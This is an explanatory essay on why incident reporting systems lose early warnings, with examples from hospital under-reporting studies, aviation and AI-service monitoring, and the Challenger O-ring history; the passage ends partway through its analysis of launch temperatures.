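# How incident reporting systems miss early warnings, and the designs that catch them

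## What an early warning is and how it reaches outsiders

Incident reporting means writing down errors, faults and close calls at work so that someone can correct their causes before they lead to an accident. Airlines, railways, hospitals, chemical plants and nuclear power plants run incident reporting systems, and in several of these industries a regulator or an independent body collects the reports nationally.

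Incident reporting systems exist because serious accidents seldom happen without warning. Corcoran argued in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) that most accidents that seem to come from nowhere had precursors nobody recognised. The supersonic airliner Concorde had about half a dozen recorded takeoffs with burst tyres or debris on the runway before its fatal crash. Hot gas had leaked past the O-ring seals on several space shuttle launches before the loss of Challenger. AI companies disclosed incidents in 2026 that had been in their own records for weeks or months. In each case a record existed, and the question is why the people who could have used it did not act on it.

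### The terms

A *near miss* is an event that caused no harm but could have done so had circumstances differed slightly. In the mid-1990s, for example, a steam pipe broke at Millstone Unit 2, an American nuclear plant. By Corcoran's account, the break injured nobody because the workers happened to be at lunch. If they had been at their posts, it would have been an accident.

Suppose, as an invented addition to the example, that an inspector had measured the pipe wall a month earlier and found it thinner than the design allowed. The thin wall is an *anomaly*, an observed departure from expected behaviour, whether or not the inspector thinks it dangerous. It is also a *precursor*, an anomaly or near miss that shares part of the causal path of a possible serious accident. A dead lamp in the corridor outside would be an anomaly but not a precursor. *Incident* is the loosest of these terms. *Checking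 for Biases in Incident Reporting* (van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) applies it to accidents, near misses and dangerous situations.

A record of a precursor becomes an *early warning* only when it reaches someone who can act on it in time to prevent the accident. The inspector's measurement becomes one if someone able to shut off the steam receives it before the pipe breaks.

Specialists differ slightly on how to define "near miss" and "precursor". The National Academy of Engineering, in *A Note on Definitions* (2004), asked workshop participants not to treat the terms as synonyms, since a near miss is an almost complete sequence of events that one more event would have turned into an accident. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, describe an accident as a sequence and a precursor as any shortened version of it; the later the sequence stops,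 the better the term "near miss" fits. They also quote NASA's definition of a precursor, which covers only anomalies whose causes are discernible today. Corcoran's definition is wider and includes any situation with some but not all of the ingredients of something worse. An investigator can apply the wider definition after the event, but a technician deciding what to report has only the causes visible at the time.

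An event can cause harm and still be a precursor. Corcoran describes how a woman died on 8 January 2002 in an operating room at St. Raphael Hospital in Connecticut after staff gave her nitrous oxide instead of oxygen. Three days later, another woman died in the same room in the same way. Whether a warning can arrive in time to prevent a repeat like this depends on two intervals. The *detection delay* is the time from an event to its discovery by the organisation responsible, and the *notification delay* is the time from discovery to telling the regulator, the affected party or the public.

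### The path from observer to outsider

A warning that ends in an outsider's action passes through seven stages.

1. Someone notices the anomaly.
2. That person records it in a log, a form or a message.
3. Someone judges it important enough to pursue.
4. Someone escalates it, passing it to a person with more authority or a wider view inside the organisation.
5. The organisation discloses it to anyone outside, such as a regulator, an affected party or the public.
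6. A receiving body (the regulator, agency or independent organisation that collects reports) analyses it, usually beside reports from elsewhere.
7. Someone with the power to change a design, a procedure or a rule does so.

Companies have long used frameworks that follow a warning largely within the organisation. Phimister and colleagues (2003), in *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry*, built a seven-stage framework from more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites, so that a site could find the weaknesses in its own programme. The later steps in the Railway Association of Canada's *Shared Lessons about Near Miss Reporting Across Industries* (2023) are cause analysis, corrective action, feedback to the people involved, and periodic checks that the correction works. Tamuz's *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004) gives the reason for following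 a warning beyond the organisation, which is that an event that looks isolated to one airline can turn out to be part of a pattern once somebody pools reports from all of them.

Tamuz notes that real cases loop back and skip steps. They also fail at different stages. Van der Schaaf and Kanse measured a loss at the second stage. They studied a Dutch chemical plant where about 200 employees filed around two reports a day, and asked operators on one shift to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days. Twenty-one operators described 33 errors they had made and corrected. They would have reported three of these to the plant's system. The sample is small and covers one kind of event, so the 9% rate can't be generalized, but the plant had an unusually good reporting record.

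At the third stage, a definition can block a warning. Tamuz recounts that air traffic controllers did not report a near miss over La Guardia Airport because it did not fit the formal definition of an "operational error". A *reporting threshold* is the legal or company definition that determines which events people must report. An event just below the threshold can be as informative as one just above it.

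Other warnings are lost after analysts have recognized them. Analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential American program, noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the wake of Boeing 757s while following them at the prescribed distance. The finding did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and nobody took corrective action until wake turbulence had contributed to several accidents.

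### How losses multiply

Modest losses at each stage add up to a large one. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that staff notice 1,000 anomalies that matter. They record half of them. Supervisors judge 60% of the recorded ones important and escalate half of those, and the company discloses 30% of what its senior managers see. The share that gets out is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045,

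or 45 warnings in 1,000. No manager along the way need have done anything that looks outrageous.

| Stage | Share that passes | Warnings left | If staff record everything | If the company discloses only 2% | If both hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded | 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Judged important | 0.6 | 300 | 600 | 300 | 600 |
| Escalated | 0.5 | 150 | 300 | 150 | 300 |
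| Disclosed | 0.3 | 45 | 90 | 3 | 6 |

If a share *p* of warnings passes a stage, perfecting that stage multiplies the number that reach outsiders by 1/*p*. If half of warnings are recorded, for example, perfect recording doubles the total. But the share that reaches outsiders can never exceed the smallest share that passes any single stage. A company that discloses 2% of the warnings that reach its senior managers would release only 20 in 1,000 even if its recording, judgement and escalation were flawless. If it discloses none, improving the earlier stages won't get any warnings to outsiders.

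The arithmetic holds the other shares fixed while one improves, but in practice they move. Johnson warns in *Motivations for Incident Reporting* that a mass of data about trivial mishaps can overwhelm the managers of a successful system, so better recording may worsen judgement at later stages. The arithmetic also follows each warning singly, although a persistent hazard produces many. If twenty warnings about the same fault each had an independent 4.5% chance of getting out, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.955²⁰, or about 60%. But the warnings are rarely independent, and when the same manager applies the same threshold to all twenty, the chance that any gets out may be little higher than for a single warning.

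### Who must report, and what the report is for

Reporting is mandatory when a law or licence obliges a person or company to report defined events, and voluntary when the observer can choose whether to report. American nuclear plants must file "licensee event reports" on serious near accidents, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed such events across the industry since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. Information about events outside the definition stays at the plant, though Tamuz adds that the Commission's on-site representative may know of them and that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, encourages managers to share them within a closed system.

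The line between mandatory and voluntary reporting can blur. Gnoni and Saleh say the European Union's Seveso Directive, which covers sites holding large quantities of dangerous substances, obliges member states to report near misses. But the 1996 text that Johnson quotes refers to near misses that member states themselves regard as technically interesting, which makes the duty close to voluntary.

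A mandatory scheme can find only what its drafters thought to define. A voluntary scheme can pick up hazards nobody foresaw, but Tamuz cautions that the number of reports depends on the incentives to report, so a rising count may mean more danger or only more willingness to report.

An agency also chooses whether to use a report to learn what went wrong or to hold someone to account. A pilot who reports a near collision to the FAA's Near Midair Collision Reporting System may face enforcement action based on that report, whereas sending the same account to the confidential scheme may earn the pilot limited immunity. Accountability also affects how agencies file reports. When two aircraft came too close, officials recorded either a controller's "operational error" or a "pilot deviation", depending on whom they held responsible, and kept the two in separate databases, which made common causes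 harder to find.

Accountability can sometimes encourage learning. Tamuz describes a blood bank where staff investigated some events that could not have hurt a patient, because those events might have prompted a regulatory inspection and so threatened the organisation.

### Near misses and Heinrich's ratio

Organisations find it hard to learn from accidents alone. Aviation and nuclear power have few accidents to study, it is hard to tell causes from coincidences in a single case, and disputes over liability can hide the facts. Near misses are more frequent and do less harm. They also show which safeguard worked or, as Johnson puts it, why accidents do not occur.

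The case for studying small events rests on the idea that they share causes with large ones. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, a writer on industrial safety, gave this idea its most famous form when he concluded from about 50,000 incidents that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 events without injury. Safety managers still picture these figures as a triangle. *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (Krause, 2010) separates two claims in the triangle, a descriptive one that severe events are rarer than mild ones, and a predictive one that cutting mild events by 20% will cut severe events by 20%.

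The descriptive claim is broadly right, but the ratio is not fixed. Bird later proposed 1:10:30:600, using different categories. Johnson cites American rail data for 1997 to 2000 in which direct employees suffered 33,738 injuries and 119 deaths, or about 284 injuries per death. Contractors suffered 1,466 injuries and 31 deaths, or about 47 per death, although Johnson's text gives 77. Contractors may do more dangerous work or may report fewer of their injuries, and we cannot tell which from the ratio. No one can check Heinrich's original figures either, because his data are not available.

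In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used data from 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death the next year by 6.6, and each additional reportable event without injury raised them by 8%. Because larger mines have more deaths and more incidents of every kind, Yorio and Moore then controlled for hours worked and for the other kinds of incident. The multiplier for disabling injuries fell to 1.37 and the increase for non-injury events fell to 2%, while injuries of middling severity no longer predicted deaths. The triangle's shape also depended on how they divided injuries into classes.

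So near misses carry some information about later deaths, but counting them reveals little of it. Even the 2% may overstate the support for the theory, because the non-injury events that mines must report are ones a regulator had already identified as dangerous, such as roof falls, explosions and fires that burn for more than half an hour. The outcome was also usually a single death, and the analysis gave a year with one death the same weight as a year with many, so it did not test whether near misses predict catastrophes.

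Evidence is mixed on whether small events share causes with large ones. Johnson reports Wright's study of 165 confidential reports from Scottish railways, in which technical faults made up 20.7% of the causes of near misses but 1.3% of the causes of unsafe acts. Remote organisational causes made up 29.7% of the causes of near misses and 54.3% of those of unsafe acts. Van der Schaaf found common causes for incidents and accidents in the Dutch chemical industry, and Yorio and Moore cite a joint study by Wright and van der Schaaf that also found consistent causes. The answer probably depends on which small events are compared with which large ones.

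A fixed ratio therefore misleads about rare disasters. A plant could halve its sprained ankles without fixing a relief valve like the one that stuck open at Three Mile Island, the American reactor that partially melted down in 1979. Krause observes that the triangle led many organisations to put disproportionate effort into minor injuries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an event as a precursor if it could damage the reactor core when combined with certain further failures. This suggests a better test, which is how few further failures would be needed, however rarely the event occurs.

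### Turner's incubation period

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, developed a theory of how such events build up. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) examined the public inquiries into three major disasters, and he expanded the theory in a book, *Man-Made Disasters*, two years later. According to the retrospective article *Barry Turner*, his sequence starts with an organisation whose members share beliefs about its hazards and take precautions to match. During the *incubation period* that follows, events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate without anyone grasping what they mean. A triggering event exposes them, and the disaster, the rescue and a revision of the old beliefs follow.

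Turner gave four groups of reasons why the events go unnoticed or misunderstood:

- People hold rigid beliefs, attend to a decoy problem that hides a larger one, or dismiss complaints from outsiders.
- Information is scattered or noisy, and strangers on the site complicate the picture.
- Precautions have fallen out of date, and people breach them without remark.
- People are reluctant to fear the worst.

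In this theory, "unnoticed" events include those that people saw but misread. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a good example. In 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle there discovered serious damage to the reactor vessel head. Corcoran lists eighteen precursors, including clogged filters, growing rust-coloured deposits, truncated inspections and news of cracks in the same alloy at similar plants. He marks only two as impossible to know directly. Most of the failures occurred at the third stage of the path, where someone has to judge that an observation matters.

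The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a serious objection to this kind of evidence. He pointed out that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out similar systems that did not. Plants that never had a disaster may have neglected just as many anomalies as those that did. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly with hindsight. Perrow's objection limits what the incubation theory can predict. It is also a reason to record anomalies in places where nothing has yet gone wrong, because without those records nobody can tell whether anomalies are signs of an incubating disaster or routine.

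## Why many anomalies are never reported

Managers and regulators can't act on an anomaly that nobody reported. The diaries from the Dutch chemical plant give an estimate of how many go unreported, but the sample is small. Hospitals allow much larger tests because nurses and doctors keep a chart on every patient, largely for reasons unrelated to safety reporting. A researcher can read the charts, list the occasions when care harmed a patient, and check how many of these events the staff reported.

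### How much harm hospital staff report

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, ran such a test at three large American teaching hospitals, chosen for their well-established safety programmes. They drew 795 adult patients at random from the October 2004 admissions and compared three ways of finding harm: the hospitals' own voluntary reporting systems, automated checks on discharge codes (the Patient Safety Indicators), and a structured chart review (the Global Trigger Tool). Together the methods found 393 events in which care had injured a patient. The chart review found 354 of these, the code checks 35 and the staff reports 4.

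Staff had reported about 1% of the known harm and none of the 22 events in the two most severe categories. Eight of those events involved a death.

The 1% figure calls for caution. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger tool, paid for part of the study, and every author had some tie to the institute. The study also defined harm broadly, as any unintended injury from care that needed extra monitoring or treatment, whether or not anyone could have prevented it. A nurse who sees a known side effect of a drug may reasonably not think of it as an incident, so staff probably reported more than 1% of actual mistakes.

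The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) got a higher figure from a national sample. Its report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) started from 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened their records, and physicians read the 420 cases they flagged and found 302 harm events. The office then described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether any incident reporting system had captured it. Of the 293 events hospitals answered for, their systems had captured 40, or 14%, including two of the 18 that ended in permanent disability or death. All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system. The true share may be somewhat above 14%, since the office asked two years after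 the events and some hospitals may have kept poor records or worried about liability.

The office repeated the exercise for patients who left hospital in October 2018. It published the results in July 2025 in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, with a companion memorandum to the agency that runs Medicare, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). Hospitals responded about 266 events, of which they had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the office could not tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16%, so the share captured is between 35% and 51%.

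| Study | Patients | Harm events | What counted as capture | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classen and colleagues | 795, in October 2004 | 393 | A voluntary report | 1% |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | 780, in October 2008 | 293 | An entry in an incident reporting system | 14% |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | 770, in October 2018 | 266 | An entry in an incident reporting or other surveillance system | 35% to 51% |

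HHS OIG interprets the change since 2012 as a sign of improvement, and it may be right. But the later study counted events captured by any surveillance system, and hospitals most often flagged these events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Much of the gain may have come from hospitals looking harder for harm rather than from staff becoming more willing to report it.

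All three studies probably understate how much goes unreported. They leave out events that left no trace in the chart, and Classen and colleagues note that researchers who watch care directly find more harm than those who read records. The studies also counted only events that hurt someone, which excludes near misses, and staff have even less reason to report those.

### Why staff do not report

In the 2012 study, hospital administrators gave a reason for each event that the systems had missed. By far the most common was that staff had not recognised the event as something to report, which administrators said was true of 62% of all the events in the sample. Some events involved no visible error, an expected side effect or only slight harm, while others happened so often that they no longer seemed worth reporting. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter-related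 events, such as infections. Unlike a fall, which happens at a particular moment, an infection builds up over days and has no obvious first witness.

Unclear definitions of harm made underreporting worse. Administrators at 34 hospitals told HHS OIG that they expected staff to report any harm, but none of those hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report, so each nurse had to decide alone what counted as harm. In the 2025 follow-up, hospitals said that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and that it was not hospital practice to record another 18%.

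A mistake that somebody catches in time is even easier to overlook. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) describes a patient whom staff had prepared for a colonoscopy before the specialist reviewed the case and cancelled it as unnecessary. The patient suffered some discomfort and the hospital lost some money, so by the usual test of harm there was hardly anything to report. But information that would have prevented the mistake had not reached the people who needed it, and the same gap could send another patient into a procedure that does real damage.

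Failure to recognise harm explains only some of the missing reports. Another 25% of the events in the 2012 study were of kinds that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Reporting all of them would have raised the share captured from 14% to 38%. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed that a colleague would file the report. Nursing homes have also failed to report obvious harm. A September 2025 HHS OIG study, listed in *Adverse Events*, found that they had not reported 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay.

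Some people stop reporting because they expect nothing to change. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* reproduces a letter from a pilot to CHIRP, a confidential British aviation programme. The pilot's airline had its crews leave one ear uncovered by the headset so they could hear each other in a noisy cockpit. The pilot and several colleagues had complained repeatedly to the airline's training and safety departments without result. In hospitals, such pessimism often seems accurate. Of the 40 events that reached reporting systems in the 2012 study, 28 led to an investigation and five to a change of policy. In the follow-up, HHS OIG had enough information to trace the outcomes of 48 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. These low numbers don't prove neglect, since a single event won't always justify a new policy, but a nurse who sees so few changes may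 well conclude that reporting is a waste of time.

The administrators did not mention fear of blame as a reason. This is weak evidence that staff were unafraid, because HHS OIG asked managers, and frightened employees are unlikely to have confided in them. Johnson writes in *Motivations for Incident Reporting* that co-pilots have kept silent even when a captain's behaviour threatened everyone on board, and that junior staff worry about seeming stupid or disloyal. He also quotes an aircraft maintenance worker whose company had rushed in a new computerised record system. The system showed some parts as fitted two or three times, and unauthorised people had altered records after engineers signed off the work. The worker had shown examples to the quality department, and asked what else to do "without losing my job and career".

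Each of these causes needs its own remedy. A clear list of reportable events helps a nurse who does not know that an infection counts. A nurse who expects a reprimand may instead need a different manager or legal protection, which later schemes provided.

### Why better-led units reported more errors

The best-known evidence on fear came from a study designed to count drug errors in hospitals. Amy Edmondson, who studied how organisations learn, joined the Harvard team running it in the early 1990s. Trained investigators measured the errors, while she measured how well each nursing unit worked as a team. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer mistakes.

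Edmondson (1996) reported in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* that, across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the highest rate was more than ten times the lowest.

It seemed unlikely that good managers were causing drug errors, so Edmondson looked for another explanation. She brought in a second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor her hypothesis, to interview and observe the staff. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses said that mistakes were natural and normal to document, and that because the drugs were so toxic, they were never afraid to tell the manager about one. Other units were authoritarian, and Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse who felt like a naughty two-year-old after making a mistake. Edmondson concluded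 that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. She thought willingness might have the larger influence where errors have serious consequences.

Edmondson studied only eight units, and they may have differed in other ways, such as how sick their patients were or how many drugs they gave, so we can't tell from her result how much of the gap came from openness. The result does show that we can't use error counts, even those collected by outside investigators, to rank units by safety without knowing how much their staff conceal.

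The number of reports equals the number of errors multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose a unit makes 100 errors a month and reports 40% of them, which gives 40 reports. A new manager then starts to discipline people for mistakes. Staff stop asking for help, errors rise to 150, and the share they report drops to 20%. The unit now files 30 reports, a quarter fewer than before, even though errors have risen by half. The manager could sincerely present the drop in reports to the hospital's board as an improvement.

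AHRQ, the US agency that collects voluntary reports from hospitals nationally, warns that no one can use these reports to calculate how often events occur, because hospitals report at different rates and the total number of events is usually unknown. Without some estimate of that total, a hospital can't tell whether few reports mean few events or many unreported ones.

### Estimating the events nobody saw

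One way to get such an estimate is capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals they can't see all at once. It needs two separate systems for detecting the same events, and a way to tell when both have detected the same one.

Suppose that over a year staff report 60 events and a team of chart reviewers finds 50. Ten events are on both lists. Staff therefore reported 10 of the 50 events that the reviewers found, or 20%. If they reported 20% of all events, and that came to 60, the total must be 300. In general, where the systems find *a* and *b* events and have *m* in common,

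N = *a* × *b* / *m* = 60 × 50 / 10 = 300.

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 10 = 100 different events, so neither system recorded the other 200. A manager who only merged the lists would think that 100 events had occurred.

The calculation assumes that the systems are independent, meaning that an event on the staff's list is as likely as any other event to be on the reviewers' list. This is often false in a hospital because some events are conspicuous to everybody. The invented figures below keep the same 60, 50 and 10 but divide the events into two kinds. Staff and reviewers each catch 40% of the conspicuous events. Staff catch 1 in 15 of the obscure events, and reviewers catch 1 in 20.

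| Kind of event | True number | Staff report | Reviewers find | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Obscure | 600 | 40 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | 650 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The formula still gives 300, but the true number is 650. Most of the overlap comes from the conspicuous events, so staff appear to catch a larger share of all events than they do. The estimate is too low when two systems tend to find the same events.

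The estimate can also be too high. If reviewers skip charts they know staff have already reported on, the overlap shrinks. With the same 60 and 50 but only five events in common, the estimate would double to 600. A small overlap also makes the estimate less precise. Even if the systems are independent, an overlap of ten gives a 95% range of roughly 150 to 410 after the usual correction for small samples.

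For hospitals the first bias seems more likely, because staff reliably report falls but seldom report catheter infections, so it is safer to treat an estimate like 300 as a minimum. We can't calculate such an estimate from the hospital studies themselves, because that requires dividing by the number of events found by more than one method, which isn't known. The three counts that Classen and colleagues published, 354, 35 and 4, add up to exactly 393, so either no event was found by more than one method or the study credited each event to a single method.

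### Capturing events automatically

If people don't report anomalies, an organisation can try to collect the information without asking them. Airlines do this with flight data monitoring. Recorders on an aircraft store its speed, height, control positions and many other measurements, which the airline copies after the flight and checks against preset limits using software. An airline might set a limit of 1,000 feet per minute on the rate of descent in the last part of an approach. If an aircraft descends faster than that, the software flags the flight for an analyst to review, whether or not the pilots noticed the problem or would have reported it. In the United States these programmes are called Flight Operations Quality Assurance, and the FAA stated in 1998 that it would not ordinarily use their data to punish airlines or pilots.

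Flight data monitoring avoids most of the causes of under-reporting, since no pilot has to recognise the event, find time to write it up or risk a reprimand. But it detects only events for which somebody has set a limit, and does not flag an approach just inside that limit. It also records what the aircraft did but leaves out most of the reasons. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* gives the example of a pilot who did not hear the warning horn and landed with the wheels up. Ground tests with three people confirmed that a new noise-cancelling headset drowned out the horn completely. A recorder could have shown that the wheels were up, but only the pilot's report connected this with the headset, which other crews might have been wearing.

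Hospitals use triggers much as airlines use preset limits. A trigger is an entry in the chart that often accompanies harm, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or a dose of an antidote. With the Global Trigger Tool, two or three trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search the charts of discharged patients for triggers. A trigger alone is not proof that care caused harm, because a patient may have needed the antidote after an overdose at home. When the reviewers find a trigger, they read further to decide whether care caused an injury and how bad it was, and a physician checks their conclusion.

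At one of their three hospitals, Classen and colleagues tested the methods against a much fuller review of all the hospital's information on each patient. The trigger tool, in which software or a checklist points to a chart and a trained person then reads it, identified 94.9% of the patients harmed by care and wrongly flagged none of the others. Voluntary reporting identified none of the harmed patients. The fully automated checks also did badly. The Patient Safety Indicators caught 5.8% of harmed patients. A broader set of discharge codes from Utah and Missouri caught 46.6%, but it also flagged about one in ten unharmed patients.

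Chart review takes time and happens after the patient has left, so its warnings can help only later patients. It also looks for injuries, so it will overlook most near misses. For these reasons, hospital administrators still value staff reports. All 34 administrators HHS OIG interviewed relied on them heavily, mainly because someone who was present can describe which step in a process failed.

Even computer systems, which log much of what they do, rely partly on people to report incidents. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024, including those in the service through which it sells access to OpenAI's GPT models. Microsoft's monitors work like an airline's preset limits. One raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. Engineers,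 customers and other people reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services.

Part of the difference comes from the immaturity of the generative AI services. Almost half (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of service. These numbers describe one company up to early 2024, and its monitors may have improved since. But some failures are hard for such monitors to detect. A language model that quickly returns a well-formed but wrong answer does not raise the failure rate or slow the service. Users were often the ones who noticed and reported bad output.

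A company that relied only on its monitors would have missed, or at least found later, 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's database. The true share was probably higher, because the database leaves out incidents that neither a person nor a monitor caught.

More sensitive monitors would catch some of the missed anomalies, but they would also raise more false alarms, and engineers have to check each alarm before dismissing it. The false alarm rate for generative AI incidents was already 11.0%, against 3.8% for other services. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, conclude that automated detection is necessary for AI systems but not sufficient. They point out that some harms are spread so thinly across users that the company running the system may have no signal of them unless the people affected complain. They also found no widely adopted system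 for collecting AI near misses, which leave no injured user to complain.

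## How recorded anomalies come to be treated as normal

Ships recovered the space shuttle's booster rockets from the sea after almost every flight, and engineers took the joints apart and measured damage to the seals in thousandths of an inch. For more than four years they described that damage in memos, tracking systems and reviews. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The warning was lost mainly at the third stage of the path, where someone has to judge that a recorded anomaly matters.

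### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Each booster consisted of four steel segments stacked end to end and connected by "field joints". Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each field joint against the burning gas inside, and a layer of putty shielded the rings. Similar rings sealed the nozzle joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

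The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 pressure test, when the booster joint opened by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close it more tightly. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening would cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". By December 1982 Marshall's management had accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint opened, and stopped classifying the joint as redundant. Several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

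By then the rings had begun to come back damaged.

| Flight | Ring temperature | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep, in a field joint | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted the possibility of more erosion |
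| January 1985 | 53°F | Hot gas past the primary ring in two field joints; first heat damage to a backup ring | Judged the condition acceptable |
| April 1985 | 75°F | A nozzle joint's primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; the backup eroded too | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it flight by flight |
| October 1985 | 75°F | Hot gas past the primary ring in two field joints | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |

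The damage of February 1984 prompted Thiokol to work out a justification for flying. Its engineers had concluded that jets of gas were shooting through small holes in the putty and burning the ring where they hit it. They calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of the ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure. Managers accepted erosion because the predicted worst case was about 5% less than the damage that ring had withstood.

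Much of this was ordinary engineering, but the original design had allowed for no O-ring erosion. Once managers had accepted a range of damage, they could take any new damage within that range as a sign that they understood the problem. The Commission found that as the damage got worse, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable.

The flight of April 1985 should have cast doubt on the argument, because the 0.090-inch limit held only if the primary ring sealed, and in a nozzle joint it hadn't. Marshall and Thiokol blamed a leak test done before launch. They decided that at 100 pounds per square inch the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing, so they raised the test pressure on nozzle joints to 200. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later asked why they hadn't doubted the calculation for field joints after the one for nozzle joints failed. Lawrence Mulloy,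 Marshall's manager for the boosters, replied that the field joints were already tested at the higher pressure.

Higher test pressure made the erosion more likely, because the test air blew holes in the putty. Nozzle rings were damaged on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100, and 88% at 200.

Marshall's launch constraint on the O-rings was supposed to stay in force until someone fixed the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it wouldn't recur. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. In December 1985 Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo asking to close the O-ring problems in the tracking system, although a team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall wanted old problems off the list. Staff marked the O-ring entry closed on 23 January 1986, five days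 before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called the closure an error, but because of it the shuttle flew without a recorded waiver.

### The argument on the eve of the launch

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. That evening they told Marshall's managers by telephone that cold would stiffen the rings and slow their movement into the gap as the joint opened. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, later compared this to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In bench tests, engineers had squeezed a ring between metal plates and then pulled the plates away. At 100°F the ring kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Boisjoly had also inspected the rings from the coldest flight, at 53°F, and found far more soot behind them than after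 any other flight. Thiokol recommended delaying the launch until the rings were at 53°F or warmer.

According to testimony to the Commission, someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Mulloy objected to what he saw as a new launch rule, proposed the night before a launch when 24 flights had already flown under the old rules. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

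Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay. The managers noted that O-rings with 0.125 inches cut out had still sealed in tests. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then recommended launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour. The Commission noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. When Challenger lifted off the next morning, its O-rings were at about 31°F (−1°C).

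### What the undamaged flights showed

Both sides in the argument had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings. Seven earlier flights had damage in the field joints, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest of these flights each had two damaged field joints. On a chart of those seven flights alone, temperature seems to make little difference.

The pattern looks different when the other flights are included. The following counts come from the Commission's list of launches and leave out one flight at 80°F whose boosters sank.

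| Ring temperature | Flights inspected | Field-joint damage | No field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 | 8 |

All four cold flights had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.004,

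or about 1 in 250.

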